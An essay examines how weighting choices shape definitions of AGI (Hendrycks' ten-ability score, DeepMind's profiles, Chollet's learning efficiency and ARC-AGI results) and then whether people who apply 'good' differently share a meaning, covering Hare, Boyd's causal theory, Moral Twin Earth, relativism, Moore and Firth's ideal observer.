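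Nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines either. In 2010 Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another, with simulations more likely when the translation program was shorter. He looked for a stable long-run distribution to show which machines turn up most often, but none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter point out that someone would then have to choose the standard. The requirement also might not exclude much. The machine that favours going left reduces every other environment to a thousandth of its former weight, which has the same effect as making each of their descriptions just 10 bits longer.

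Even if someone found a uniquely natural machine, we could still ask why simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. Their appeal seems to conflate which explanation to believe with how much each success is worth. Occam's razor is advice about the first, and applying it to the second requires a further argument. For example, a family hiring a carer wants someone who will do well in a house with stairs, medicines and a confused grandfather, even though that environment would take a very long program to describe. They don't care how well the carer plays noughts and crosses, which has a short description.

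### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper's list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from factor analyses of test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100. The table shows the paper's results for two OpenAI models.

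| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, planning, others' beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating text, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
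| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognizing and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reaction time, reading speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now well behind the best systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for only these two on the project's website. A November 2026 paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, still relied on the original table.

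GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights greatly affect how close GPT-5 seems to AGI. It would score 97 per cent if only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, with equal weights, but 32 per cent if long-term memory storage had half the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally.

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how one divides up the list of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a version of the theory that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, so long-term memory has a fifth of the total weight. If we merged them and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61. Within abilities, the weights are often unequal. Fluent recall,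 which includes listing uses for a pencil, is worth 6 points, while avoiding made-up facts is worth 4.

A system that gets full marks on every ability will score 100 however we weight them, so the threshold for AGI depends only on which abilities are on the list and what full marks require. Leaving an ability out gives it a weight of zero. The older theory lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or muscles. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory, but its measure of generality gives half the weight to a sensory and motor domain. On that measure, a chatbot with perfect scores for reasoning and no ability to sense or move would get 0.5 out of 1. The theory supports both lists of abilities but doesn't specify their weights.

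Other critics object to taking an average at all. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage. It gets 9 points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets excellence in one domain hide the absence of another. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives zero to any system that lacks one of the abilities, including GPT-5.

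Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which seems to favour a stricter scoring rule than an average. They also write that other weightings could be reasonable, that the total could mislead, and that evaluators should report all ten scores alongside it.

### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's framework reports a profile across faculties instead of a total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, 2026) has its own list of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Mathematics, literacy and speed are not on the list, though the paper proposes measuring speed separately. It also proposes giving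 the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the profile shows what percentage of people the system outperforms.

A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties has passed a demanding test that needs no weights between faculties. But profiles alone cannot rank two systems with different strengths. Weights are also needed within each faculty. For example, evaluators must combine many memory tasks into one memory score, which Burnell and colleagues say can be done in many ways. The choice of comparison group matters too, since a system can outperform a larger share of people in a sample with fewer graduates.

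### Chollet's definition by learning efficiency

An AI system can perform a task well because its designers built in the solution or because it has practised millions of times. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They would get equal marks on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first learned more intelligently. The definition accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

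Legg and Hutter argue that a measure of intelligence shouldn't account for computing resources. If a rat could learn as well as a human with its smaller brain, they say, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent. Their measure does reward learning quickly from experience, so they are closer to Chollet on that point.

Chollet defines efficiency relative to a "scope of tasks", and the weights enter the definition through that scope. He accepts that any measure of intelligence is tied to such a scope and recommends the human scope for general AI. A scope suited to bats, by contrast, might include finding moths by echo.

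Chollet's definition underlies the ARC-AGI tests, in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzles. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's top score was 62.7 per cent with a standard setup, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The first score shows how the model compares with others under identical minimal conditions, while the second shows what it can do with the tools its maker designed for it.

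In the more generous setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. This is a real achievement by Chollet's standard, but it depends on measuring efficiency by the number of actions. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, whereas Astra's runs cost thousands of dollars. If efficiency were measured by energy use, people would very probably win. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of life.

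### What precision buys, and what could justify the weights

An exact definition lets us find the choices it depends on. Leike and Hutter could prove their results only because Legg and Hutter had written down a formula. Vague claims are much harder to examine. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

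Fixing a definition in advance also makes it harder to cheat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, credits the ten-ability approach with this advantage, because anyone who wants to drop the abilities a system lacks after seeing its results must openly revise the definition. But the weights in a formula are still a choice, even when the formula is perfectly precise and applies to every possible system.

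One way to justify the weights is by a purpose. A company that wants software to answer its telephones should weight speech recognition heavily and musical judgment hardly at all. Carnap judged explications in much the same way. According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. This definition gives no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own parents. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of general intelligence, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A purpose can therefore justify weights to people who share it, but people who want to forecast unemployment have reason to choose different weights from people who want to understand minds.

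Weights could also be justified by how well they predict something. Researchers could score a hundred AI systems on the ten abilities, record how much paid work each completes, and calculate which weights best predict the results. If equal weights predicted badly, an employer would have a good reason to abandon them. But weights that predict paid work might not predict how well a system teaches children, so, as with IQ tests, someone still has to choose what to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

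Weights often matter less for comparing people, because their scores on different mental tests are correlated, so many sets of weights give similar rankings. The same may be true of successive AI models, whose abilities tend to rise together as developers use more computing power to train them. Weights matter much more for comparing a person with GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for retaining new information. A tax office might reasonably prefer GPT-5 for a single self-contained calculation and a person for work that requires remembering last week's cases.

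## Whether people who apply "good" differently mean the same thing

Two psychologists who give different weights to memory and vocabulary can write their weights down and see that they are measuring different things, but nobody writes down weights for "good". Suppose a woman breaks a promise to her brother because it will make the rest of the family happier. One neighbour calls this good and another says it isn't. They may be disagreeing about a single quality, or they may be using one word for two qualities, as Carnap thought scholars had done with "probability". In the second case, no single account of "good" could hold for both neighbours. To tell which case this is, we need to know what makes a word mean the same thing when different people use it.

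### The missionary and the islanders

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare described an extreme case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island with a grammar book that gives the islanders' word for "good". The islanders use it to commend people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps, while the missionary uses "good" to commend people who are meek and gentle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement, all the speakers use "good" as a "general adjective of commendation" but apply it by criteria that hardly overlap.

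One influential approach to working out what each side's word refers to, which draws on work by Donald Davidson and David Lewis, is to interpret speakers charitably, by choosing the referent that makes most of what they say with the word true. On this approach, the islanders' word refers to something like boldness and the missionary's to gentleness. When the islanders say that a scalp hunter is good and the missionary says he isn't, both statements are then true, and the speakers are talking past each other.

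This seems wrong. An English visitor and an American host who argue about whether football players may throw the ball to each other have nothing left to argue about once they realize they have different games in mind. But if the missionary and the islanders found out exactly what the other side commended, they would only then start to argue about what should be commended.

Hare explained this by saying that "good" has two kinds of meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls descriptive and prescriptive. A word has descriptive meaning to the extent that facts determine when it applies. It has prescriptive meaning if accepting a statement containing it commits a person to some command or choice. Calling a knife good recommends it to anyone choosing a knife. It also suggests that the knife is sharp, but only because people agree about what they want from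 knives. The missionary and the islanders share the prescriptive meaning of "good" but not the descriptive one. In Hare's view, they clash as two people do when one shouts "Stop!" and the other "Go on!"

This non-cognitivist view has trouble with sentences in which nobody is commending or condemning anything. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" hasn't condemned lying. Yet "wrong" must mean the same there as it does in "Lying is wrong", or the two sentences together would not imply that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. McPherson writes in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism* that this difficulty, known as the Frege-Geach problem, still troubles non-cognitivists.

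Philippa Foot raised a different doubt, about whether people could apply moral words to just anything. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* recounts the example of someone who claims it is wrong to run around a tree right-handed. Foot found the claim unintelligible, whereas Hare thought it was intelligible but mistaken. If Foot was right, "good" and "wrong" have some fixed descriptive content. The islanders would still be intelligible, since many societies have admired warriors.

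Moral realists usually respond to Hare by rejecting charity. The villager who tests mushrooms with a silver spoon illustrates the problem with it. If we decided what "poisonous" refers to only from the mushrooms the villager calls poisonous, it would refer to whatever blackens silver, and the villager would never be mistaken, even about a mushroom that killed them. A more careful interpreter would also consider the villager's general beliefs about poison, such as that it kills people. Whether we reject charity or apply it more carefully, people can apply a word very badly and still be talking about the same thing as everyone else.

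### Boyd's causal theory

Realists then need another account of what fixes the referent. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and others argued that names and words for natural kinds refer through causal connections rather than descriptions. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, illustrates this with Thales, the Greek philosopher who is supposed to have held that everything is water. If "Thales" meant "the Greek philosopher who held that all is water", the name would refer to whoever fitted that description. On the causal theory, it refers to the man originally given the name, because each later speaker picked it up from an earlier one. We can therefore refer to him even if we are wrong about what he believed.

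Richard Boyd extended this idea to moral words in 1988. His account has four steps:

1. "Good" is like "water" or "gold", in that it names something whose nature people have to discover. (G. E. Moore had argued that no description in non-moral terms means the same as "good". Boyd can agree.)
2. A word refers to the property that causally regulates its use. A property does this if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.
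3. A natural property regulates people's use of "good" in this way.
4. So "good" refers to that property, even when the speaker has many false beliefs about it.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote Boyd's examples of such mechanisms: people have roughly accurate ways of recognizing easy cases, pass on roughly true beliefs, and defer to experts. Boyd says little about which property regulates "good", but David Brink, who defends a similar view, suggests that good things are those that help humans survive and flourish.

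In a hypothetical town, parents call it good to beat disobedient children. Some of them notice that beaten children grow up frightened, and they tell their neighbours. After a few generations, nobody in the town calls beating good. On Boyd's account, human flourishing may have been regulating the town's use of "good" all along. If so, the parents who praised beating were talking about the same property as their descendants, and they were wrong about it.

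Boyd's theory therefore allows the missionary and the islanders to mean the same property by "good", provided that this property regulates how both sides use the word. They could then really disagree, and at least one side would be mistaken. The theory limits how wrong a word's users can be, because they must have some tendency to apply it correctly.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this account with a thought experiment adapted from one of Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". If a visitor from Earth says "My glass is full of water" and a local says "Your glass is not full of water", they are not contradicting each other, because the visitor is talking about H2O and the local about XYZ.

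On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They deliberate with these words, criticize one another with them, and usually want to do what they call right. But a different property regulates their use. Suppose that on Earth it is the property of maximizing happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is the property of conforming to certain duties, including a strict duty to keep promises. (Horgan and Timmons don't believe that a single moral theory fits everyone on Earth. They grant it to Boyd for the sake of argument.)

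Now suppose a traveller from Earth breaks a promise there because doing so makes everyone happier, and says "That was right." A local replies "No, it wasn't." On Boyd's account, the traveller's "right" refers to maximizing happiness and the local's refers to doing one's duty, so both statements are true and the speakers have merely misunderstood each other. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the two would translate each other's word as "right" and see themselves as disagreeing about morality.

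Geirsson states the reasoning in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Suppose that a moral word refers to the property that regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate "right" on the two planets.
3. So "right" means different things on the two planets.
4. If so, the traveller and the local cannot have a genuine moral disagreement.
5. But they can have one.
6. So a moral word does not simply refer to the property that regulates its use.

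A realist who rejects this conclusion and keeps Boyd's theory has to say that each planet's claims are true in its own sense of "right". That is the "one easy step" to relativism in Horgan and Timmons's title. They call such a theory chauvinistic because it ties a word's meaning too closely to how one group happens to use it.

They also think the problem may arise on Earth. Putnam once described a deep disagreement with a colleague, Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both philosophers had thought hard about the question, and neither seemed to be missing any facts. If different properties regulate their uses of "wrong", Boyd's theory implies that they weren't disagreeing. Boyd could reply that properties regulate a whole community's use of a word, and that Putnam and Nozick learned their moral vocabulary from much the same community.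 This is a fair reply for two professors at one university, but Boyd can't use it for two planets, or for Hare's missionary and islanders before they met.

Horgan and Timmons argued against a form of moral realism, but the intuition behind their case also counts against the argument that "good" can have no universal definition. If the traveller and the local really disagree, people can apply a moral word by systematically different standards and still mean the same thing by it.

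### Whether the two planets really disagree

Some philosophers deny that the disagreement is real. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, argues that the thought experiment leaves out too much, and that the appearance of disagreement fades once we fill in the details. David Merli fills in some of them by supposing that people on both planets have finished their moral inquiries. People on Earth have objections to strict duties that they regard as decisive, people on Moral Twin Earth have answers that they regard as decisive, and neither side can say anything that affects the other's view. Merli suggests that we might then doubt whether they are discussing the same subject.

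McPherson objects that this depends on what "finished" means. If inquiry on one planet ended because of effective propaganda, the two sides could still share a concept, just as the followers of Trofim Lysenko, whose false biology the Soviet state promoted, were still talking about heredity. If "finished" means that inquiry has gone as it ideally should, people on the two planets will presumably disagree about what ideal inquiry is, and we can ask whether they mean the same thing by "ideal". In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons also defend the intuition against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain it away.

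In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the Moral Twin Earth argument, because the theory includes an epistemic constraint, which is a condition on what users of a word are in a position to know. This defense works only if the constraint rules out Horgan and Timmons's stipulation that each planet's word successfully tracks a different property.

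A more direct reply is to accept that speakers on the two planets don't disagree, as Rubin (2014) proposes in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*. The realist still has to explain why they seem to disagree. One explanation is that their desires conflict, since the traveller favours breaking certain promises and the local opposes it. Realists can accept this, because they agree that moral beliefs usually come with such attitudes. But it is the non-cognitivist's explanation, and nothing in realism leads us to expect it. As the encyclopedia entry on disagreement points out, the realist's theory of moral language then gets no support from some of the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

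Geirsson thinks the argument fails earlier, at the assumption that people need a shared meaning to disagree. For example, I might say at a party that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. You see that I mean Phil, and you say that Phil is shorter. In fact, Phil's martini glass contains water, and the only man drinking a martini is standing behind him. My words refer to the other man, but I used them to refer to Phil, so we disagree about Phil's height. Geirsson adds that seventeenth-century scientists disagreed about phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist.

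These examples show that people can disagree without using words that have the same referent. It is less clear that they explain how people from the two planets could disagree. You and I both had Phil in mind, and we could have settled the matter with a tape measure. The traveller and the local both have the broken promise in mind, but to disagree they also need a common question about it. They may agree completely on whether it maximized happiness and whether it violated a duty.

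### Other ways to fix a shared referent

Several realists accept the intuition about Moral Twin Earth and look for a theory of reference that fits it. One idea is that a word's role in reasoning fixes what it refers to. For example, anyone who infers "It is cold and wet" from "It is cold" and "It is wet", and infers each of those from the combination, means "and" by whatever word they use. Ralph Wedgwood argues that "ought" also has a defining role, namely that believing you ought to do something commits you to intending to do it. A word with this role on both planets has the same referent on both, however differently people apply it. If the word lacks the role on one planet, the inhabitants there have a different concept and the dispute is verbal.

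This explains the intuition better than Boyd's theory does, because it relies on the similarities that make us think people on the two planets disagree. The difficulty is explaining how a word's role determines what it refers to. The rules for "and" determine exactly when a sentence containing it is true, but a commitment to intend something doesn't obviously determine which acts we ought to do. Wedgwood tries to solve this by claiming that intention by its nature aims at action worth choosing. Many people will doubt this when they think of a smoker who intends to have another cigarette while believing it isn't worth it.

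Another idea, which Mark van Roojen has applied to the problem, is that some properties, called reference magnets, attract reference. People once mistook iron pyrites for gold, but that doesn't mean "gold" referred to both, because the two together don't form a real category in nature the way gold alone does. The acts that maximize happiness and the acts that conform to duty overlap a good deal, so if only one magnet is near both sets of acts, "right" could refer to it on both planets.

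There may be no such magnet, or there may be two. McPherson, drawing on James Dreier, raises another difficulty with a case in which people on Moral Twin Earth have a second word. They apply it to exactly the acts we call right, but never use it to make decisions or criticize anyone. Their word "right" applies to somewhat different acts but has as much practical importance as ours, so it still seems the better translation. This suggests that no theory can explain the meaning of moral words while ignoring what people do with them.

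Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" differently. He derives it from a general theory of how to interpret people's thoughts, combined with assumptions about what is actually right and reasonable, so someone who doubts those assumptions will doubt the explanation too.

All of these proposals need to work for more than moral words. A rule under which moral words share a referent whenever people seem to disagree would be easy to invent, but it would look contrived if it applied to no other words. Boyd's theory at least covered "water" and "gold" as well as "good". But McPherson notes that every informative theory of reference runs into serious trouble somewhere, so we may learn more about theories of reference than about goodness from the failure to find one that suits "good".

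Even a successful theory of what "good" refers to might not provide what people want from a shared meaning. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines a traveller who knows everything we ought to do and everything we "ought-twin" to do, in the Moral Twin Earth sense. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five but ought-twin not to. The traveller makes no factual mistake and still has to decide whether to kill. Clarke-Doane writes that an "omniscient semanticist could not resolve our practical dilemma" by working out which property our word picks out.

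He uses an example from Matti Eklund to argue that reference magnets would not help here. Two communities have different standards for "tasty", and one community's word happens to pick out a more natural property because its members like foods containing a particular chemical element. Nobody would conclude that these people have better taste in food.

One could reply that knowing what you ought to do settles what to do, and that a traveller who asks "But which should I follow?" has already been told. Clarke-Doane answers that this claim is either factual, in which case it has a twin version, or expresses a commitment, in which case the non-cognitivist was right about what ends deliberation. The reply seems stronger than he allows, because if every ordinary "should" has an answer, it is hard to say what the traveller is still asking. But he is right that agreeing on which property "good" refers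 to would not make people choose the same acts.

### Relativist answers

Relativists can hold that different people's moral words refer to different properties. On the simplest version of relativism, to call an act wrong is to report your own disapproval of it. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, she is saying that she disapproves of it and he is saying that he doesn't. Both statements can be true, so on this view Jane and Eric aren't disagreeing. Moore made this objection in 1912, and it applies to many later versions of relativism.

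Many statements in ordinary language work this way. In an example from Horgan and Timmons, Jones says "The national president is a crook" and Smith says "The national president is not a crook". Both may be right if they are talking about the presidents of two different countries. But Jones and Smith would stop arguing once they realized this, while Jane and Eric would keep arguing after learning that they have different standards.

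More careful relativists can explain some moral disagreement. If "wrong" means roughly "forbidden by my moral standards", two people who share the same standards can hold incompatible beliefs about whether those standards forbid eating meat. Disputes between people with different standards remain a problem. Some relativists, such as David Wong and James Dreier, explain these as clashes of attitude, as Hare does. Jane and Eric then disagree in attitude, but it may be unclear why the relativist still needs to call their moral judgments beliefs.

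Assessor relativism, a more ambitious answer, holds that Jane affirms and Eric denies the same claim, but that whether the claim is true depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. The claim that eating meat is wrong is true by Jane's standards and false by Eric's. Nobody can consistently regard both of them as correct, because nobody can judge by both sets of standards at once. Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane have developed views of this type in work on faultless disagreement. For example, if you say that liquorice is tasty and I say that it isn't, I am denying what you said, but neither of us seems to have made a mistake.

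Assessor relativism would give "good" a shared meaning without a single correct standard. It is less clear whether it can explain how both sides of a moral disagreement could be "faultless". By Jane's standards, Eric's belief is false, which looks like a fault. To call them both faultless, she would have to stop applying her standards, and then she could no longer say that eating meat is wrong. A relativist can say that Eric is faultless because his belief is true by the standards he accepts. But a moral realist can also allow that Eric reasoned well from mistaken principles. "Faultless" also fits a dispute about liquorice much better than one about slavery, where people who condemn slave traders mean that the traders were wrong.

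### Arguing about how to use the word

In 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The astronomers who objected had the same information about Pluto's size and orbit but disagreed about how astronomers should use the word. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell call disputes of this kind metalinguistic negotiations. The parties may mean different things by the word, and both may be saying something true, but each is also promoting a way of using it.

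This can explain how the traveller and the local disagree even though they mean different things by "right". Each is arguing for a particular use of the word, and the outcome matters because people use it to praise, blame and make decisions. The same explanation fits many arguments about "intelligent". When a mother in Ghana counts responsibility as part of being smart and a psychologist does not, they may be disputing which qualities should count as intelligence.

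The main objection is that the same problem arises with the word "should". The traveller says that people should use "right" for acts that maximize happiness, and the local says that they should use it for acts that conform to duty. If their different standards gave "right" two meanings, they probably give "should" two meanings as well, and the two speakers are talking past each other again. They could then negotiate how to use "should", but they would need another word to do so.

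This objection is not much of a problem for the astronomers, because they share a purpose, the useful classification of objects in space, and can ask which definition serves it better. People who disagree about "right" may not share a purpose. Still, the objection is more damaging to some philosophers than to others. A realist who wants every moral dispute to be a conflict of beliefs gains nothing by turning it into a dispute about "should". Someone who is content to say that the parties have conflicting plans for a shared word, as Hare would have been, needs no further account of the dispute.

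### Words for "good" in other languages

Moral Twin Earth is imaginary, but linguists can compare real languages. In an early example, Peter Geach observed in *Good and Evil* that the Greek word *agathos* has a range of uses very like that of "good". This could be a coincidence, but Geach thought that the two words might express the same concept.

Geach also argued that the concept could be the same even though good things share no single feature. "Good" works like "big". A big flea is a small animal, so big things share no single size, but "big" isn't ambiguous. Similarly, what makes a knife good is different from what makes a doctor good. Geach thought it "mere prejudice" to suppose that "good" must either stand for one condition or be hopelessly ambiguous. Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* uses this feature of "good" to answer Horgan and Timmons. This answer works best where people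 agree about what a thing is for, as they do with knives, whereas the islanders and the missionary disagree about what makes a good human being.

Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard make the much broader claim that every language has words for "good" and "bad", and that nobody can define these words in simpler ones. Their method is to paraphrase a word in simpler words, then paraphrase those, until they reach words they could only explain circularly. They call these words semantic primes. Their list has grown from 14 in 1972 to about 65, and includes "I", "you", "want", "know", "good" and "bad". They then look for an equivalent of each prime in other languages by testing whether speakers can say certain simple sentences, such as "something good happened" or "this person did something bad".

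Wierzbicka used the same method to conclude that "right" and "wrong" are not universal. Many languages have no exact equivalent of this pair, and she traces its importance in English to the history of English-speaking culture. So the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" may not translate into every language, even if "good" does.

Critics, including Nick Riemer, doubt that the method can establish so much. Suppose a language has one word for things that English speakers would call good, beautiful or correct. Wierzbicka and Goddard can say that the word has several senses, one of which is the universal "good". Another linguist might say that it has a single, broader meaning with no English equivalent. If linguists can always divide a word into senses until one fits, it is hard to see what would count as a language without a word for "good". Failing to find a simpler paraphrase is also only weak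 evidence that none exists.

If Wierzbicka and Goddard are right, though, their result would support a shared meaning for "good", since people who apply the word by very different standards would still be using the same basic concept. But we would learn little from it about what makes an act good, since a word that nobody can paraphrase may still refer to something whose nature we can discover. The shared concept would also be very broad, covering good soup and good weather as well as good deeds.

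### Whether every culture has a concept of morality

To call something "morally good" rather than just "good", people must distinguish moral matters from others, and some societies may not make that distinction. It is not entirely clear even in English, where *Is Moral a Dirty Word* finds no "simple plain-man's usage" of "moral" for philosophers to follow.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel thought that even young children distinguish morality from convention. They tend to say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be all right with the teacher's permission. Turiel inferred that people treat rules about harm, justice and rights as independent of authority, and conventions as dependent on it. If children everywhere drew this distinction, every culture would have something like our idea of morality, whatever word it used.

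Later studies found that these features do not always occur together. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, to people in Brazil and the United States. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said such acts would be wrong even in a country where they were customary. In 2007, the philosopher Stephen Stich and his colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which many adults treated a rule about serious harm as if it depended on custom. They said it would be wrong for a ship's officer to have a sailor whipped today, but that it was acceptable three hundred years ago, when whipping was a common punishment.

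Stich concludes that philosophers who look for the boundary of morality may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Edouard Machery argues that the distinction between moral and other norms is a historical invention. In his view, people in every society have norms and can say that something is good or that someone ought to do it, but only some societies put certain norms into a special class called "moral".

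The sailor and flag cases are good evidence against Turiel's way of distinguishing moral norms from conventional ones. They are weaker evidence that many cultures make no such distinction, because people could treat some norms as especially serious without having a word for them or a clear rule for identifying them. Even if Machery is right, it doesn't follow that moral claims hold only locally, just as the history of thermometers doesn't show that claims about temperature do. But if he is right, it is harder to compare moral opinions across cultures. An interviewer could probably ask in any language whether it is bad to break a promise, but might have to explain the question when asking whether it is morally wrong.

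## Proposed definitions of moral goodness and what disagreement does to each

If people share a meaning for "good", we can still ask what goodness is. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, some of "good" and others of "right" or "wrong". We can test them on Jane and Eric's dispute about whether eating meat is wrong. A successful definition should make clear what they disagree about and what would make one of them correct.

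### Moore's open question argument

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, he thought goodness was a simple property, distinct from anything that science studies. He accused hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham and evolutionary thinkers such as Herbert Spencer of committing a "naturalistic fallacy" by denying this. His argument goes roughly as follows:

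1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some description, such as "pleasant".
2. Then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" means the same as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?", and nobody who understands the words could wonder about the answer.
3. But people can wonder about it. A man who enjoys watching his rival fail may ask himself whether his enjoyment is good. The question is open.
4. So "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".
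5. Every other description fails the same test.
6. So "good" stands for a simple property that has no definition.

The argument also works for other moral words. "It maximizes pleasure, but is it right?" seems just as open (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Moore himself thought only "good" was indefinable. He took "What is good?" to be the central question of ethics and defined the other moral words in terms of "good" (Sinclair 2019).

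The best-known reply accepts step 4 and rejects step 6. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do, even if competent speakers have to discover this. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2011) list this distinction first among the objections to Moore, and Boyd's causal theory of reference depends on it. Moore's argument therefore counts against a definition that reports what speakers mean by "good", but not against one that states what goodness is.

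Even step 4 is open to doubt. Native English speakers use "the" correctly every day, yet they could reasonably wonder whether a linguist's definition of it is accurate. A correct definition of "good" might be just as hard to recognize.

In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) prefer a more modest version of the argument that takes definitions one at a time. If someone proposes that being wrong is the same as causing great pain, we can ask whether an act could cause great pain without being wrong. A battlefield surgeon who sets a broken leg without anaesthetic causes great pain but does nothing wrong, which is evidence against the proposal. This version is useful, but it can't show in advance that every definition will fail.

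On Moore's view, Jane and Eric disagree about whether eating meat produces less of a simple property than avoiding it would. Their disagreement is genuine as long as they mean the same property. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, doubt that a follower of Moore could ever establish that they do. If only moral words can pick out the property, it is hard to see how anyone could check that two English speakers mean the same one, or that a Croatian who says "moralno dobro" means it too.

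### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if any ideal observer would disapprove of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Kawall calls the paper perhaps the best-known explicit defence of ideal observer theory.

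Each trait of the ideal observer corrects a fault that people already recognize in moral judgments. For example, *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* notes that it would be odd for someone to disapprove of an act while believing they had the facts about it wrong. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because it would be circular to define "wrong" in terms of an observer who knows what is wrong.

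Under this definition, Jane and Eric's dispute about meat is about how certain imaginary people would react. These people would know exactly what a pig feels in a slaughterhouse and how much a diner enjoys the bacon, and they would have no stake in the outcome, as a farmer or a pig would. Jane and Eric can contradict each other because they are talking about the same people. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this point.

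But normal people differ in temperament. Two observers could know and imagine all the same facts, and one could be horrified by the slaughterhouse while the other was unmoved. Not every ideal observer would then disapprove of eating meat, so the definition would make Eric right, even if a thousand observers agreed with Jane and only one agreed with him.

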